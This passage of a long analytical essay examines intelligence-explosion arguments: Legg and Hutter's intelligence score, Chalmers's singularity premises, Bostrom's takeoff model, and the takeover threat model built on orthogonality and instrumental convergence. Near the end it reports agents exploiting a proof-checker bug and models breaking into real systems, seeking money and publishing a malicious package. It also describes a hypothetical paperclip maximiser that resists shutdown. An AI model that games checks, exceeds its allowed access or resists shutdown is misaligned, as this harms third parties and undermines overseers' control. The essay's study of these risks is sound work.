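The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, much as a recipe's length depends on the language. The formula therefore needs a "reference machine", a particular universal computer on which to count the bits. Suppose there were only three environments and two agents, A and B:

| Environment | Description | Weight | A's expected reward | B's expected reward |
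|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Third | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.9 |

A scores 0.25 + 0.025 + 0 = 0.275, and B scores 0.125 + 0.1125 + 0.028 = 0.266, so A is slightly more intelligent. On another reference machine, the first environment might take 4 bits to describe, which would reduce its weight to 1/16. The same agents would then score 0.088 for A and 0.172 for B, putting B well above A.

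Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that the problem has no limit. They construct a reference machine that gives great weight to an environment with a "hell", in which any departure from a chosen pattern of behaviour means zero reward for ever. An AIXI that uses this machine follows the pattern as long as it expects even a little reward from doing so, and therefore never learns that the hell doesn't exist. When scored with an ordinary machine, it can do almost as badly as any agent could. A suitable choice of scoring machine can also bring any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, as close as you like to the top score. Leike and Hutter, the latter of whom invented AIXI, conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

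Defenders point out that any universal computer can simulate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so changing the machine can't lengthen any description by more than that. Legg and Hutter expect the choice between simple reference machines to make little difference to highly intelligent agents. But the ranking can still change even when there is a limit on how much each score can change. Two extra bits can cut a score by at most three-quarters, and in the toy case A lost about two-thirds of its score, which was enough to put it behind. With a translation program of 20 bits, a score could change by a factor of about a million.

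A second reply is to allow only "natural" machines. Leike and Hutter agree that their own machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory test of naturalness. Requiring a short translation to and from some standard machine still leaves the standard machine to be chosen. A rigged machine also doesn't have to be very odd. Programs for the ordinary machine need only about ten extra bits to run on one rigged so that AIXI obeys the threat whenever it expects a reward above one thousandth. Averaging over machines doesn't help either, since *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) finds that it produces the same class of weightings as picking a single machine.

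People could agree on a machine, as *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes for the related theory of prediction. The case for doing so is stronger in prediction. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that changing the machine keeps the form of a guarantee about prediction errors, with constants that depend only on the two machines. A predictor sees the right answer whatever it guessed, whereas an agent that never tries an action may never learn its result. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, say that theorists often consider the choice of machine irrelevant in the limit but concede that it may matter in practice.

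Leike and Hutter prove that no agent can do at least as well as another in every environment and better in some, because for any agent there are computable environments that reward its particular behaviour and punish any other. Even a superintelligence could not beat humans in every environment, so any claim that one agent is more intelligent overall depends on how the environments are weighted. The formula therefore doesn't give one objective ranking, though a ranking on an agreed machine can still be useful.

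### A scale with no human mark

The formula places intelligence on a continuum from agents that act at random up to AIXI. The top is defined mathematically, without reference to people, and the human level isn't marked. Legg and Hutter don't know where people would fall on the scale, but they suspect that our brains are so specialised for our own senses that we might not score much higher than some learning algorithms. If so, there is no obvious reason for progress to stop at our level. Genewein and colleagues rely on the score informally for their view that no sharp line is needed. The score can't be used to locate where superintelligence begins, because superintelligence is defined by comparing machines with humans.

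The score also doesn't measure speed. Agent and environment take turns, so the agent can think for any length of time without affecting its score. Bostrom's speed superintelligence would therefore score no higher than the ordinary mind it copies. Legg and Hutter leave out efficiency on purpose, arguing that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

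### Chalmers's three steps

Chalmers set out in 2010 to state Good's argument so precisely that an opponent would have to say which step fails. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as the average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

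1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise of Chalmers's argument holds only "absent defeaters". He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI by about 2040, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

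Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster.

The second premise requires AI to be made by an "extendible method", one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children isn't an extendible method. Nor is brain emulation alone, because a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is extendible because developers can improve the algorithm or train the system for longer. Developers have improved language models in both ways for years, so this premise now looks like the best supported of the three.

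The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Good needed much the same premise but gave no argument for it. The thesis fails if returns diminish, if there is an upper limit nearby, or if greater intelligence doesn't make a better designer. In its favour, Chalmers observes that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person let Turing design a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. This is evidence that a small advantage can matter a lot once, but it is weak evidence that the gains would continue for dozens of generations.

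Chalmers also admits that the argument depends on the scale, because growth that is proportional on one scale may level off on another. The Legg-Hutter score, for example, can't exceed 1, so an agent that scored 0.5 could improve by 10% only seven times. He requires a scale that matches our intuitive judgements of intelligence, but those judgements are least reliable for minds far beyond ours.

### Doing without intelligence

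Chalmers gives a second version of the argument that does not rely on a single quantity called intelligence. It assumes a capacity G that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, because a good enough programmer can write a program that programs better than the programmer does. It also assumes that G correlates with some capacity H that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. If G explodes, H therefore explodes too.

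Whether the ability to design AI systems correlates with other abilities is an open question. Chalmers finds a correlation more plausible for doing science than for being happy, and he warns that abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines. The correlation can be indirect, since a brilliant designer might create happy systems without being happy itself. Today's AI systems, which are better at some tasks than others, seem to justify the warning. An intelligence explosion confined to programming would not produce superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, unless the programs could then build systems that were good at everything else.

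Defeaters are whatever stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others. They include disasters, shortages of resources, active prevention and unwillingness. Chalmers thinks motives are the most likely obstacle, because people may decide against building AI+, or an AI+ may see that a successor would not be in its interests. When he raised the possibility of a government ban with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they thought the United States wouldn't impose one, since a foreign power might then develop such systems first.

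### The replies

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries, and Chalmers answered them in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012). By his rough count, four writers fully endorsed the idea of an intelligence explosion, eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and seven rejected it. Only three of those seven engaged with his premises in detail.

Hutter was one of the four supporters, but in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) he complains that Chalmers "cleverly circumvents" the question of what intelligence is. He also asks who would notice an explosion. If a virtual society sped up uniformly, its members would feel no change, and people outside might see only noise. Chalmers replies that the members could compare themselves with slower processes, and that better algorithms would make a visible difference even if faster hardware didn't.

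The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller improvements reaches a limit, and that no method can be extended forever. Chalmers answered that his argument stipulates a minimum gain for each generation and needs an extendible method only to get from AI to AI+. He is right about the logic, but McDermott's doubt then applies to the stipulation, and Chalmers conceded that he had no knockdown argument for AI++. He relied instead on speed, imagining a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project. But in 2010 he had said that speed alone doesn't count as intelligence, so he can claim only something close to an explosion.

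Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher, argued from the theory of computation that ordinary computers can't create machines of a more powerful computational class. Chalmers's reply seems decisive. Mice, average people and Einstein may all belong to the same class, so a machine could be far more intelligent than Einstein without belonging to a more powerful one. The economist Robin Hanson thought Chalmers's conclusion too weak to be interesting, because existing trends, such as rising IQ scores, would lead to superintelligence anyway. Chalmers replies that at three points a decade, people would gain 90 points in 300 years, which would be AI+ at best.

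Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised a more damaging objection to Chalmers's argument from evolution. Anyone who asks whether intelligence evolves easily will find that it evolved on their own planet, even if it evolves on only one planet in a trillion. Our own existence is therefore poor evidence that evolution produces intelligence easily, or that engineers could copy the process. Chalmers thinks that clever animals on distant branches of the evolutionary tree, such as octopuses, still count as evidence. But he now gives the argument from evolution a secondary role and relies mainly on brain emulation.

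Chalmers was mildly disappointed that no commentator examined the proportionality thesis, on which he thought the whole argument might depend. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad later attacked its assumptions about growth. A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences had already found a way to test it by substituting teachers for machines. A "superteacher" would be better than anyone at teaching teachers, so each generation of teachers would surpass the last and there would be a "teaching explosion", which nobody expects. Chalmers suggests that the limits of the human brain would bring diminishing returns, and that designers of AI may not face the same limits. That is a real difference, but it removes only one possible cause of diminishing returns.

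## Bostrom's "Superintelligence" on forms, routes and speed of arrival, 2014

Chalmers could not show how quickly the returns to self-improvement would diminish. Bostrom takes up that question in his 2014 book, after asking what kinds of superintelligence are possible and how people might create one.

### Three forms

Bostrom divides superintelligence into three forms. A speed superintelligence is a human-like mind that runs much faster, and a collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller minds. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

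The simplest speed superintelligence would be a brain emulation, a working computer copy of somebody's brain, running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times normal speed, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do about a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The rest of the world would seem almost to stand still. Bostrom says that if your mind ran ten thousand times faster and a friend dropped a teacup, you could watch it fall for several hours, though a fall from table height would seem to last only a little over an hour.

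The collective form can include organisations, which Bostrom had ruled out in 1998, but existing ones would need enormous improvement to qualify, far more than a better conference format or a 50% increase in the world's population would bring. His example of a society that would qualify is MegaEarth, an imagined planet with our technology and a million times as many people. If one person in ten billion is a genius like Newton or Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once.

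A commenter in the discussion of *Superintelligence 5* doubts that extra people would help so much. By their count, important advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much, so total output hardly changed. They blame poor organisation. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries, and one asked whether science would keep its present pace with the staff it had in the 1700s, which seems very unlikely. But under either explanation, 700,000 Newtons would make far fewer than 700,000 times as many discoveries as one.

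Nobody has met a mind of higher quality than the best human ones, so Bostrom explains quality through lesser abilities. Whthe brains of whales and elephants probably have more raw computing power than ours, these animals lack complex language and can hardly plan ahead. Some people can't recognise a simple tune although their minds are otherwise normal. Bostrom infers that mental talents depend on particular wiring as well as on size and speed, and that there may be useful talents no human has. A mind with such talents might be as far above us as we are above chimpanzees. The examples are good evidence that wiring matters but weaker evidence that humans lack important talents, though it would be surprising if evolution had given us all of them.

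### Whether one form could produce the others

Bostrom argues that each form of superintelligence could develop the technology to create the other two, and so could eventually do whatever they can. He calls this "indirect reach", and adds that humans have the same indirect reach if we are able to build any superintelligence at all.

This is convincing for a quality superintelligence, which should be able to develop faster hardware and better organisation fairly easily. In the other direction, a fast mind or a vast population could build a quality superintelligence only if ordinary minds can find the necessary ideas. Bostrom thinks some problems may be beyond any number of ordinary people. He doubts, for example, that an office building full of hack writers could produce the equal of Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*.

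The forms are harder to compare by what they can do directly, without first building something else. Speed helps most with long chains of sequential steps, and numbers help with work that can be divided up. Bostrom thinks quality superintelligence would "in some vague sense" be the most capable form. *Superintelligence 5* suggests that a comparable speed superintelligence could do anything a collective one could, since it can do the parts of a task one after another and loses no time on communication. A group may bring a wider range of approaches, but a single fast mind could try different approaches at different times.

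### The advantages of digital minds

Bostrom expects machines to go much further than brains in all these respects. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. Nerve signals travel at no more than 120 metres a second, while machines can communicate using light, which travels at 300 million metres a second, 2.5 million times faster. Faster signals also allow a larger brain. If a signal has to cross a brain and return within a hundredth of a second, a biological brain can be only about 0.6 metres across, but an electronic one could be as large as a dwarf planet.

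These ratios don't mean that a machine would think millions of times faster than a person, because the brain uses billions of slow parts at once. A computer that imitated them all would use most of its speed to do so.

The advantages in memory and software may matter more. People can hold only four or five items in working memory, and a machine could hold far more. Bostrom had already argued that one AI could copy a skill from another, and he now imagines a billion copies of a program that pool their new knowledge every hour. Genewein and colleagues add that identical systems could share the adjustments that learning makes to their networks, though they warn that an agent may not be able to learn good decisions just from records of another agent's experience. They also report a contrary argument by the researcher Neil Lawrence, that people have to form compact, abstract ideas because they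 communicate so slowly, and a machine with fast connections might never need to. Training on human writing seems to give machines many of our abstractions anyway, but Genewein and colleagues aren't sure that this is enough.

### Five routes

Bostrom thinks artificial intelligence will probably be the first route to reach superintelligence, but he has little idea when. He considers rerunning evolution on a computer, which would mean simulating some 10^25 neurons over a billion years. To finish within a year, the computer would have to do between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second, whereas the fastest machine of 2013 performed 3.4 × 10^16. He says a century of further hardware progress wouldn't close the gap, though at the growth rate he gives, it would just reach the bottom of the range. Engineers could also greatly reduce the computation needed by selecting only for intelligence, but he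 can't tell whether the reduction would be five orders of magnitude or twenty-five, so he admits that the estimate is almost no help in predicting a date.

Bostrom also describes a "seed AI", a program that improves its own design, at first by trial and error and with help from its programmers. He thought it conceivable, though unlikely, that somebody would soon write one on an ordinary personal computer. Genewein and colleagues point out that progress has instead come mainly from ever larger training runs.

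The second route is whole brain emulation, which Chalmers had mainly relied on. Machines would slice and scan a preserved brain, software would turn the images into a model of its neurons, and a powerful computer would run the model. Bostrom thinks this will eventually work because it needs better equipment but no new theory. He ruled it out for the next fifteen years or so, citing a technical roadmap that estimates the equipment will be available around the middle of the century. Researchers had known since the mid-1980s how the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* connect, but nobody had emulated even that brain, partly because a wiring map doesn't show how strong each connection is. Bostrom again expects AI to succeed first, since partial knowledge of the brain would help people build brain-like AI before they could copy a whole brain.

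Bostrom considers biological enhancement "clearly feasible", and his main example is embryo selection. Doctors would test several embryos from the same parents and implant the one whose genes predict the highest intelligence. If scientists knew all the common genetic variants that matter, choosing the better of two embryos would add 4.2 IQ points on average. The best of ten would add 11.5, the best of a hundred 18.8 and the best of a thousand 24.3.

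These figures fit a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 7.5 points. The best of ten embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or 11.5 points, and the best of a thousand is 3.24 above, or 24.3 points. A hundred times as many embryos therefore gives little more than twice the gain. Selecting again in each generation produces much larger gains, because each round starts from a higher average. Bostrom's upper limits for choosing one embryo in ten each generation are 65 points after five generations and 130 after ten.

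Ten human generations would normally take two or three centuries, but if biologists could turn an embryo's stem cells into sperm and eggs, they could breed a new generation in the laboratory about every six months. Bostrom allows five to ten years to collect the genetic data, ten for the practice to spread and twenty to twenty-five for the children to reach working age, so he expects no large effect before about 2050. He thinks this route could produce at least weak superintelligence. The larger projected IQ gains are hard to interpret because IQ tests rank people against one another, and there is nobody to compare with someone 130 points above average.

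Bostrom considers brain–computer interfaces an unlikely source of superintelligence. Surgery is risky, and a healthy person can get most of the benefits from an ordinary screen. The eye already sends the brain nearly ten million bits a second, and we are limited by how fast we can make sense of them. One brain also couldn't simply download another's thoughts, because every brain stores ideas in its own way. To build a device that translated between them, its makers would have to understand the brain so well that they could probably build an AI directly.

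Networks and organisations improve constantly but slowly. People put a vast amount of effort into making them more efficient, and humanity's total capacity grows by perhaps a couple of percent a year. Bostrom thinks networks and organisations might produce a weak collective superintelligence in the long run, but will more probably help people make progress on the other routes. He also considers whether the internet might "wake up", and concludes that this would be a form of AI.

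Like Vinge, Bostrom takes the number of routes as a reason to think that we will eventually reach superintelligence. But the five routes are less independent than a list suggests. By his own account, the interface route and the internet version of the network route both end in AI, and he expects emulation research to help researchers achieve AI.

### Takeoff and the growth equation

Bostrom uses "takeoff" for the passage from human-level AI to a machine far more capable than all of humanity combined. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, which gives governments time to negotiate treaties and try out new policies. A moderate one lasts months or years. A fast one lasts minutes, hours or days, so the outcome depends on preparations made beforehand. The speed of a takeoff is separate from how long human-level AI takes to arrive, so a takeoff could come very late and still be very fast.

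He models its speed with one equation:

dI/dt = O / R

- I is the system's intelligence, and dI/dt is how fast it grows.
- O is optimization power, the amount of design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality.
- R is recalcitrance, the system's resistance to that effort.

The equation is close to a definition. As Bostrom notes, we can work out the recalcitrance from the effort and the resulting improvement, so some value of R will fit any history of growth. To predict growth, we need to know how O and R change as the system improves.

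Suppose the system does all the work of improving itself, so that O is proportional to I. Let intelligence start at 1 and choose units in which it initially grows by 1 a year.

- If recalcitrance is constant, dI/dt = I. Growth is proportional to intelligence, so it is exponential: I = e^t, where t is the time in years.
- If recalcitrance falls in proportion as intelligence rises (R = 1/I), dI/dt = I². Then 1/I falls steadily by 1 a year, so I = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite after exactly one year.
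- If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence (R = I), the two cancel and dI/dt = 1. Growth is linear: I = 1 + t.

| Time | Rising recalcitrance | Constant recalcitrance | Falling recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 months | 1.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 months | 1.75 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 11 months | 1.92 | 2.50 | 12 |
| 1 year | 2 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 5 years | 6 | 148 | – |

The three systems are hard to tell apart for the first few months, so early measurements would not reliably show which case applied. A small difference in recalcitrance can also change the outcome completely. If recalcitrance fell only in proportion to the tenth root of intelligence, the curve would still reach infinity, but after ten years instead of one.

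*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats the infinity as a sign that the model must break down before that date, perhaps because the system runs into some limit. The paper also finds that infinite growth is harder to get than the equation suggests. Some growth is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date, for example when the rate is proportional to I × log I. The equation also assumes continuous improvement, while in practice each AI takes time to build the next. If every generation takes six months, there can be only ten in five years, and ten finite gains can't add up to infinity. Reaching infinity at a finite date requires the time per generation to shrink rapidly towards zero, which is a serious restriction for any system that needs long training runs or new chips.

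### Whether there is one quantity to grow

The equation treats intelligence as a single number. Fodor finds three concepts of intelligence in the book: the ability to do most or all of the mental tasks that people can do, a single quantity rather like IQ, and skill at prediction and planning. Fodor objects that the argument needs more than one of these. It says that a superintelligence must be good at designing AI because designing AI is one of the tasks that people can do, which relies on the first concept. But a superintelligence's intelligence can grow in proportion to itself only if intelligence is a single quantity.

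Fodor thinks this leaves Bostrom with a dilemma. If intelligence is a mixture of separate skills, each may need its own improvements, and there is no single number to put into the equation. If it is one quantity like IQ, a machine could have a lot of it and still be useless at building AI. One reader replied that an AI could improve several abilities at once, and that a few basic features might account for most human reasoning. Fodor answered that this doesn't match the human mind or the history of AI, and that Bostrom needs to give evidence for such features.

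Fodor is right that the evidence is missing, and the uneven abilities of current models make a single quantity look less plausible. But the growth argument only requires the ability to do AI research to feed back on itself, as in Chalmers's second version. Some recent economic models replace intelligence with the efficiency of AI programs, meaning how much work they do with a given amount of computing. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that these models describe an explosion in the amount of labour. They could describe an enormous workforce of human-level AIs, which might be a collective superintelligence but not one of higher quality.

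### Why Bostrom expects a fast or moderate takeoff

Bostrom admits that a fast or moderate takeoff would have no precedent. The Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries, and the Agricultural Revolution took longer. He still thinks a slow takeoff is unlikely, because he expects optimization power to rise and recalcitrance to be low around human level.

Bostrom's reasons for low recalcitrance concern algorithms, knowledge and hardware. Programmers might be missing only one last insight, and the machine would leap past human level when they found it. We may also misjudge progress, because the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein looks huge to us but may be tiny on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees. On knowledge, he imagines a system that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at a computer's speed. It would master the whole Library of Congress within weeks.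 Its owners could also improve it by buying more computers.

*Superintelligence 6*, another post from the reading group on the book, sets out the argument in ten steps but doesn't accept it. A commenter asks why a machine that could read so fast wouldn't have read most of the internet on its way to human level. Developers have since done roughly that, training language models on much of the internet while the models were still well below human level in many respects, so this source of sudden improvement is largely gone. Another comment argues similarly that a project that could gain from cheap computers would already have bought them. Both are good objections to a sudden jump, but growth could still be fast for other reasons.

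Bostrom expects optimization power to rise first because success attracts money and talent. *Superintelligence 6* looks for evidence in renewable energy, where government funding rose steeply around 1980, and finds surprisingly little effect on measures of technical progress. This is only one case, and the author had not studied it in depth.

The larger increase would come after what Bostrom calls the crossover, the point at which the system does most of the work of improving itself. Before then, the feedback can be very weak. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster. If Google's employees spend 0.5% of their working time on searches, they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast. To reach the crossover, a project has to contribute more to its own progress than the rest of the world does. *Superintelligence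 6* describes Bostrom's account of how a project would get that far as the most controversial part of the argument. Bostrom gives no figures for how much optimization power would grow or where the crossover lies.

### Whether research gets harder too quickly

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that growth in machine intelligence would slow because researchers make the easy discoveries first and each later advance takes more work. In terms of the equation, recalcitrance would rise. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that it now takes about 18 times as many researchers to keep Moore's law going as it did in the 1970s.

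*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes an economic model that shows how much this matters. In the model, technology A improves at a rate proportional to L^λ × A^(1−β), where L is the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1, and it is lower the more researchers duplicate one another's work. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth is slower than exponential whenever β is above zero.

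The result changes if AI does the research and A is its efficiency. With a fixed stock of computers, doubling the efficiency doubles the number of artificial researchers, so L is proportional to A. The rate of progress is then proportional to A^(1+λ−β). Growth is faster than exponential if λ is greater than β, and slower than exponential if λ is smaller. For example, with λ at 0.75, a β of 0.5 gives an explosion and a β of 1 doesn't. So Thorstad's observation doesn't rule out an explosion, but whether one happens depends on the values of λ and β, which can't simply be assumed.

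Genewein and colleagues reply that artificial researchers would be much easier to multiply than human ones. They estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective computing would then increase about tenfold a year, enough to run 18 times as many AIs after about 15 months. They therefore think the increasing difficulty of research may be only a minor obstacle.

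The comparison is a little too favourable. Research gets harder as discoveries accumulate, however quickly they are made, so artificial researchers who made decades of progress in a year would also use up decades' worth of easy ideas. They would have to wait for experiments too, as Genewein and colleagues acknowledge. A large temporary acceleration seems much easier to defend than one that continues to superintelligence.

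### Four pathways and seven frictions

Genewein and colleagues discuss four ways to get from AGI to superintelligence. Developers could keep scaling up computing, data and models, or they could find fundamentally new methods. Many AIs could form groups that are far more capable than their members, or AI could speed up its own development. These could all happen at once, and progress on one could help the others.

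Bostrom's routes mostly concern how to reach or exceed human-level intelligence for the first time, while these routes all begin with AGI. The groups of AIs are close to his collective superintelligence. If effective computing increased tenfold a year, it would grow ten-billion-fold in a decade, and each AI running today could become more copies than there are people. The copies would form a digital MegaEarth, although they might all have the same blind spots. Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question how much a group of near-identical AIs can gain from working together.

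They list seven things that could slow or stop this progress, each with something that might offset it.

| Friction | The difficulty | What might offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good new training material | Simulations, data that AIs generate, more efficient learning |
| Resources | Money, chips and energy can't grow fast enough | Income from AI, better efficiency, more construction |
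| Current methods | Large neural networks of today's kind can't reach AGI | New methods, perhaps with AI's help |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort | Large numbers of artificial researchers |
| Abstraction | AIs that learn from human ideas can't form new ones | Learning directly from the world, large groups of AIs |
| Evaluation | Nobody can test superhuman ability quickly and reliably | AI help with testing, though the problem remains open |
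| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition lead to restrictions | Economic and military competition |

To explain the abstraction problem, Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained only on science from before Newton. Their intuition, which they did not test by experiment, is that such a model is very unlikely to be able to reason its way to general relativity. AI systems have since proved theorems that people had not, but a new proof doesn't necessarily need a new concept, so those results don't show whether AI can form new concepts.

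The evidence for the evaluation problem is better. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which AI agents had to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. Self-improvement has the same weakness, because a system may make no real progress if it can't tell a better successor from one that merely scores better.

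### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom cares about the speed of takeoff largely because it affects who ends up in control. A project has a decisive strategic advantage if its lead is so great that everyone else combined could not stop it from doing as it likes. The faster the takeoff, the more likely one project will finish before its rivals have properly begun.

A short delay becomes decisive only if growth is faster than exponential, or if reaching a particular level of ability immediately gives a project an overwhelming advantage. Suppose two identical projects start three months apart. If recalcitrance rises, the leader is 1.2 times as capable as its rival after six months and only 1.04 times after five years. If recalcitrance is constant, the ratio stays at about 1.28. If recalcitrance falls, the ratio is 1.5 after six months and 4 after eleven, when the leader has reached 12 and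 its rival 3.

The example also assumes that the projects learn nothing from each other. A rival may copy the leader's methods, hire its staff or steal its software, all of which would narrow the gap. According to *Superintelligence 6*, Robin Hanson doubts that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world. A lead in intelligence also wouldn't immediately give a project more power. Genewein and colleagues stress that even a superintelligence would need time to run experiments and build things. During that time it would depend on factories, energy and computers that other people might still control.

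## Bostrom's argument that superintelligence would be dangerous, and its critics

If one superintelligence gained a lead that nobody could overcome, our future would depend on its goals. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom argues that those goals could be almost anything, and that a wide range of them would give the superintelligence reason to harm us. In his 2014 book, he adds claims about power and programming, and asks whether doom is the default outcome.

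### Four premises

Bostrom doesn't set the argument out formally, but it comes to roughly this:

1. Orthogonality: more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake.
2. Instrumental convergence: agents with very different final goals would have reason to seek many of the same means, such as resources and their own survival.
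3. Decisive advantage: the first superintelligence might become so powerful that nobody could stop it.
4. Difficulty of specification: its makers would find it very hard to give it a goal that a superintelligence could safely pursue.

Bostrom adds that people are made of useful atoms and depend on many more atoms to stay alive. The first superintelligence could therefore have the power and a reason to do things that would kill us all.

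The claims in the book's summary of the argument differ in strength. The first superintelligence "may" shape the future of life from Earth, "could easily" have goals unlike ours, and "would likely" have reasons to acquire resources without limit. Orthogonality and decisive advantage are claims about what could happen. The argument relies on the claims about convergence and specification to get from possible to likely, so those two need the most support.

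### Any goal with any intelligence

Bostrom argues that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal. For example, a highly intelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. There are a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

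The thesis requires a narrow meaning of "intelligence", which Bostrom takes to be skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. In this sense, the thesis is hard to deny, because an agent can plan for any goal. It also fits David Hume's view that beliefs never motivate action without a desire, but it doesn't depend on that view. Even if some beliefs did motivate by themselves, an agent could have a stronger desire that overrode them, or could be highly intelligent without forming them.

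In a footnote, Bostrom says that the orthogonality thesis concerns logical possibility. It doesn't imply that anyone could easily give a superintelligence a chosen goal, or establish which goals real systems will have. A possible goal can still be very unlikely, as it would be for a person to care only about counting sand. Bostrom answers that human minds form a small cluster among all possible minds, and that an artificial mind could be much less like us than an evolved alien would be. Today's language models learn from human writing, which may bring them closer to this cluster than he expected, though a system can describe human goals without having them.

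### The same means for different ends

Bostrom names five things that would help with almost any final goal, building on earlier work by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro:

- Survival: an agent that still exists next year can work on its goal next year.
- Stable goals: if its goals change, its future self will stop working on the present ones.
- Greater intelligence, which leads to better decisions.
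- Better technology, which gets more out of the same materials.
- Resources, which a capable agent can turn into computers, backup systems, defences and nearly anything else.

Each of these instrumental goals has exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. An agent with a reliable adviser may have little use for more intelligence of its own. Bostrom uses the sea squirt larva to show how the need for intelligence can fall. The larva swims until it finds a good rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its brain.

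Unlimited resources are worth pursuing only if they are easy enough to acquire. Bostrom thinks they would be for a superintelligence without rivals, because it could begin to colonise much of the observable universe by launching a single self-copying spacecraft. An agent with poorer technology, or with competitors as strong as itself, might not find expansion worthwhile. The most dangerous form of convergence therefore also depends on the agent having a decisive advantage.

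Bostrom argues that many intelligent agents are "likely" to pursue these means because they are useful for a wide range of possible goals. That is reasonable for an agent that plans far ahead and has no conflicting concerns. But developers don't pick goals at random from that range, so being useful for many of them doesn't make these means likely to be pursued.

Some recent evidence comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In September 2026 it assessed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 looked for money and accounts it needed for its next step, then published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed.

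The model looked for money and accounts without being told to, because they would help with its task, as instrumental convergence predicts. But Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide evidence, and some of the models tried to stop the task. The setting was also a hacking exercise, where the task is to gain access. The incidents are evidence that a model will seek the means to a narrow goal with too little regard for harm, but not that it has a goal of surviving or accumulating resources indefinitely.

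Anthropic blames recklessness and "biased reasoning", a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way lets the task continue. Mythos 5 kept describing the internet it had reached as a simulation. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A superintelligence would presumably be better at telling a simulation from the real world, which might prevent this mistake but wouldn't by itself make the system less willing to cause harm.

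### How a harmless goal could go wrong

Programmers would try to give a superintelligence a harmless goal. An Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) article on Bostrom's book explains how he thinks they could fail.

One kind of failure is perverse instantiation, in which the machine achieves its goal in a way that fits the wording but not the intention. If the goal is to make people smile, the machine could paralyse their facial muscles into smiles. If the programmers forbid interference with the muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. The machine might know that nobody meant this and do it anyway, because its goal is to produce smiles.

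Another is infrastructure profusion, in which the machine turns far too much of the world into equipment for a goal that seems innocent. Bostrom's best-known example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It starts with some wire and a factory, then acquires more metal and improves its technology and its own intelligence, because each of these would let it make more paperclips. People might switch it off or change its goal, which would mean fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to stop them. No number of paperclips is enough, so it never has a reason to leave the remaining matter alone, including us, and none of these steps requires it to hate anyone.

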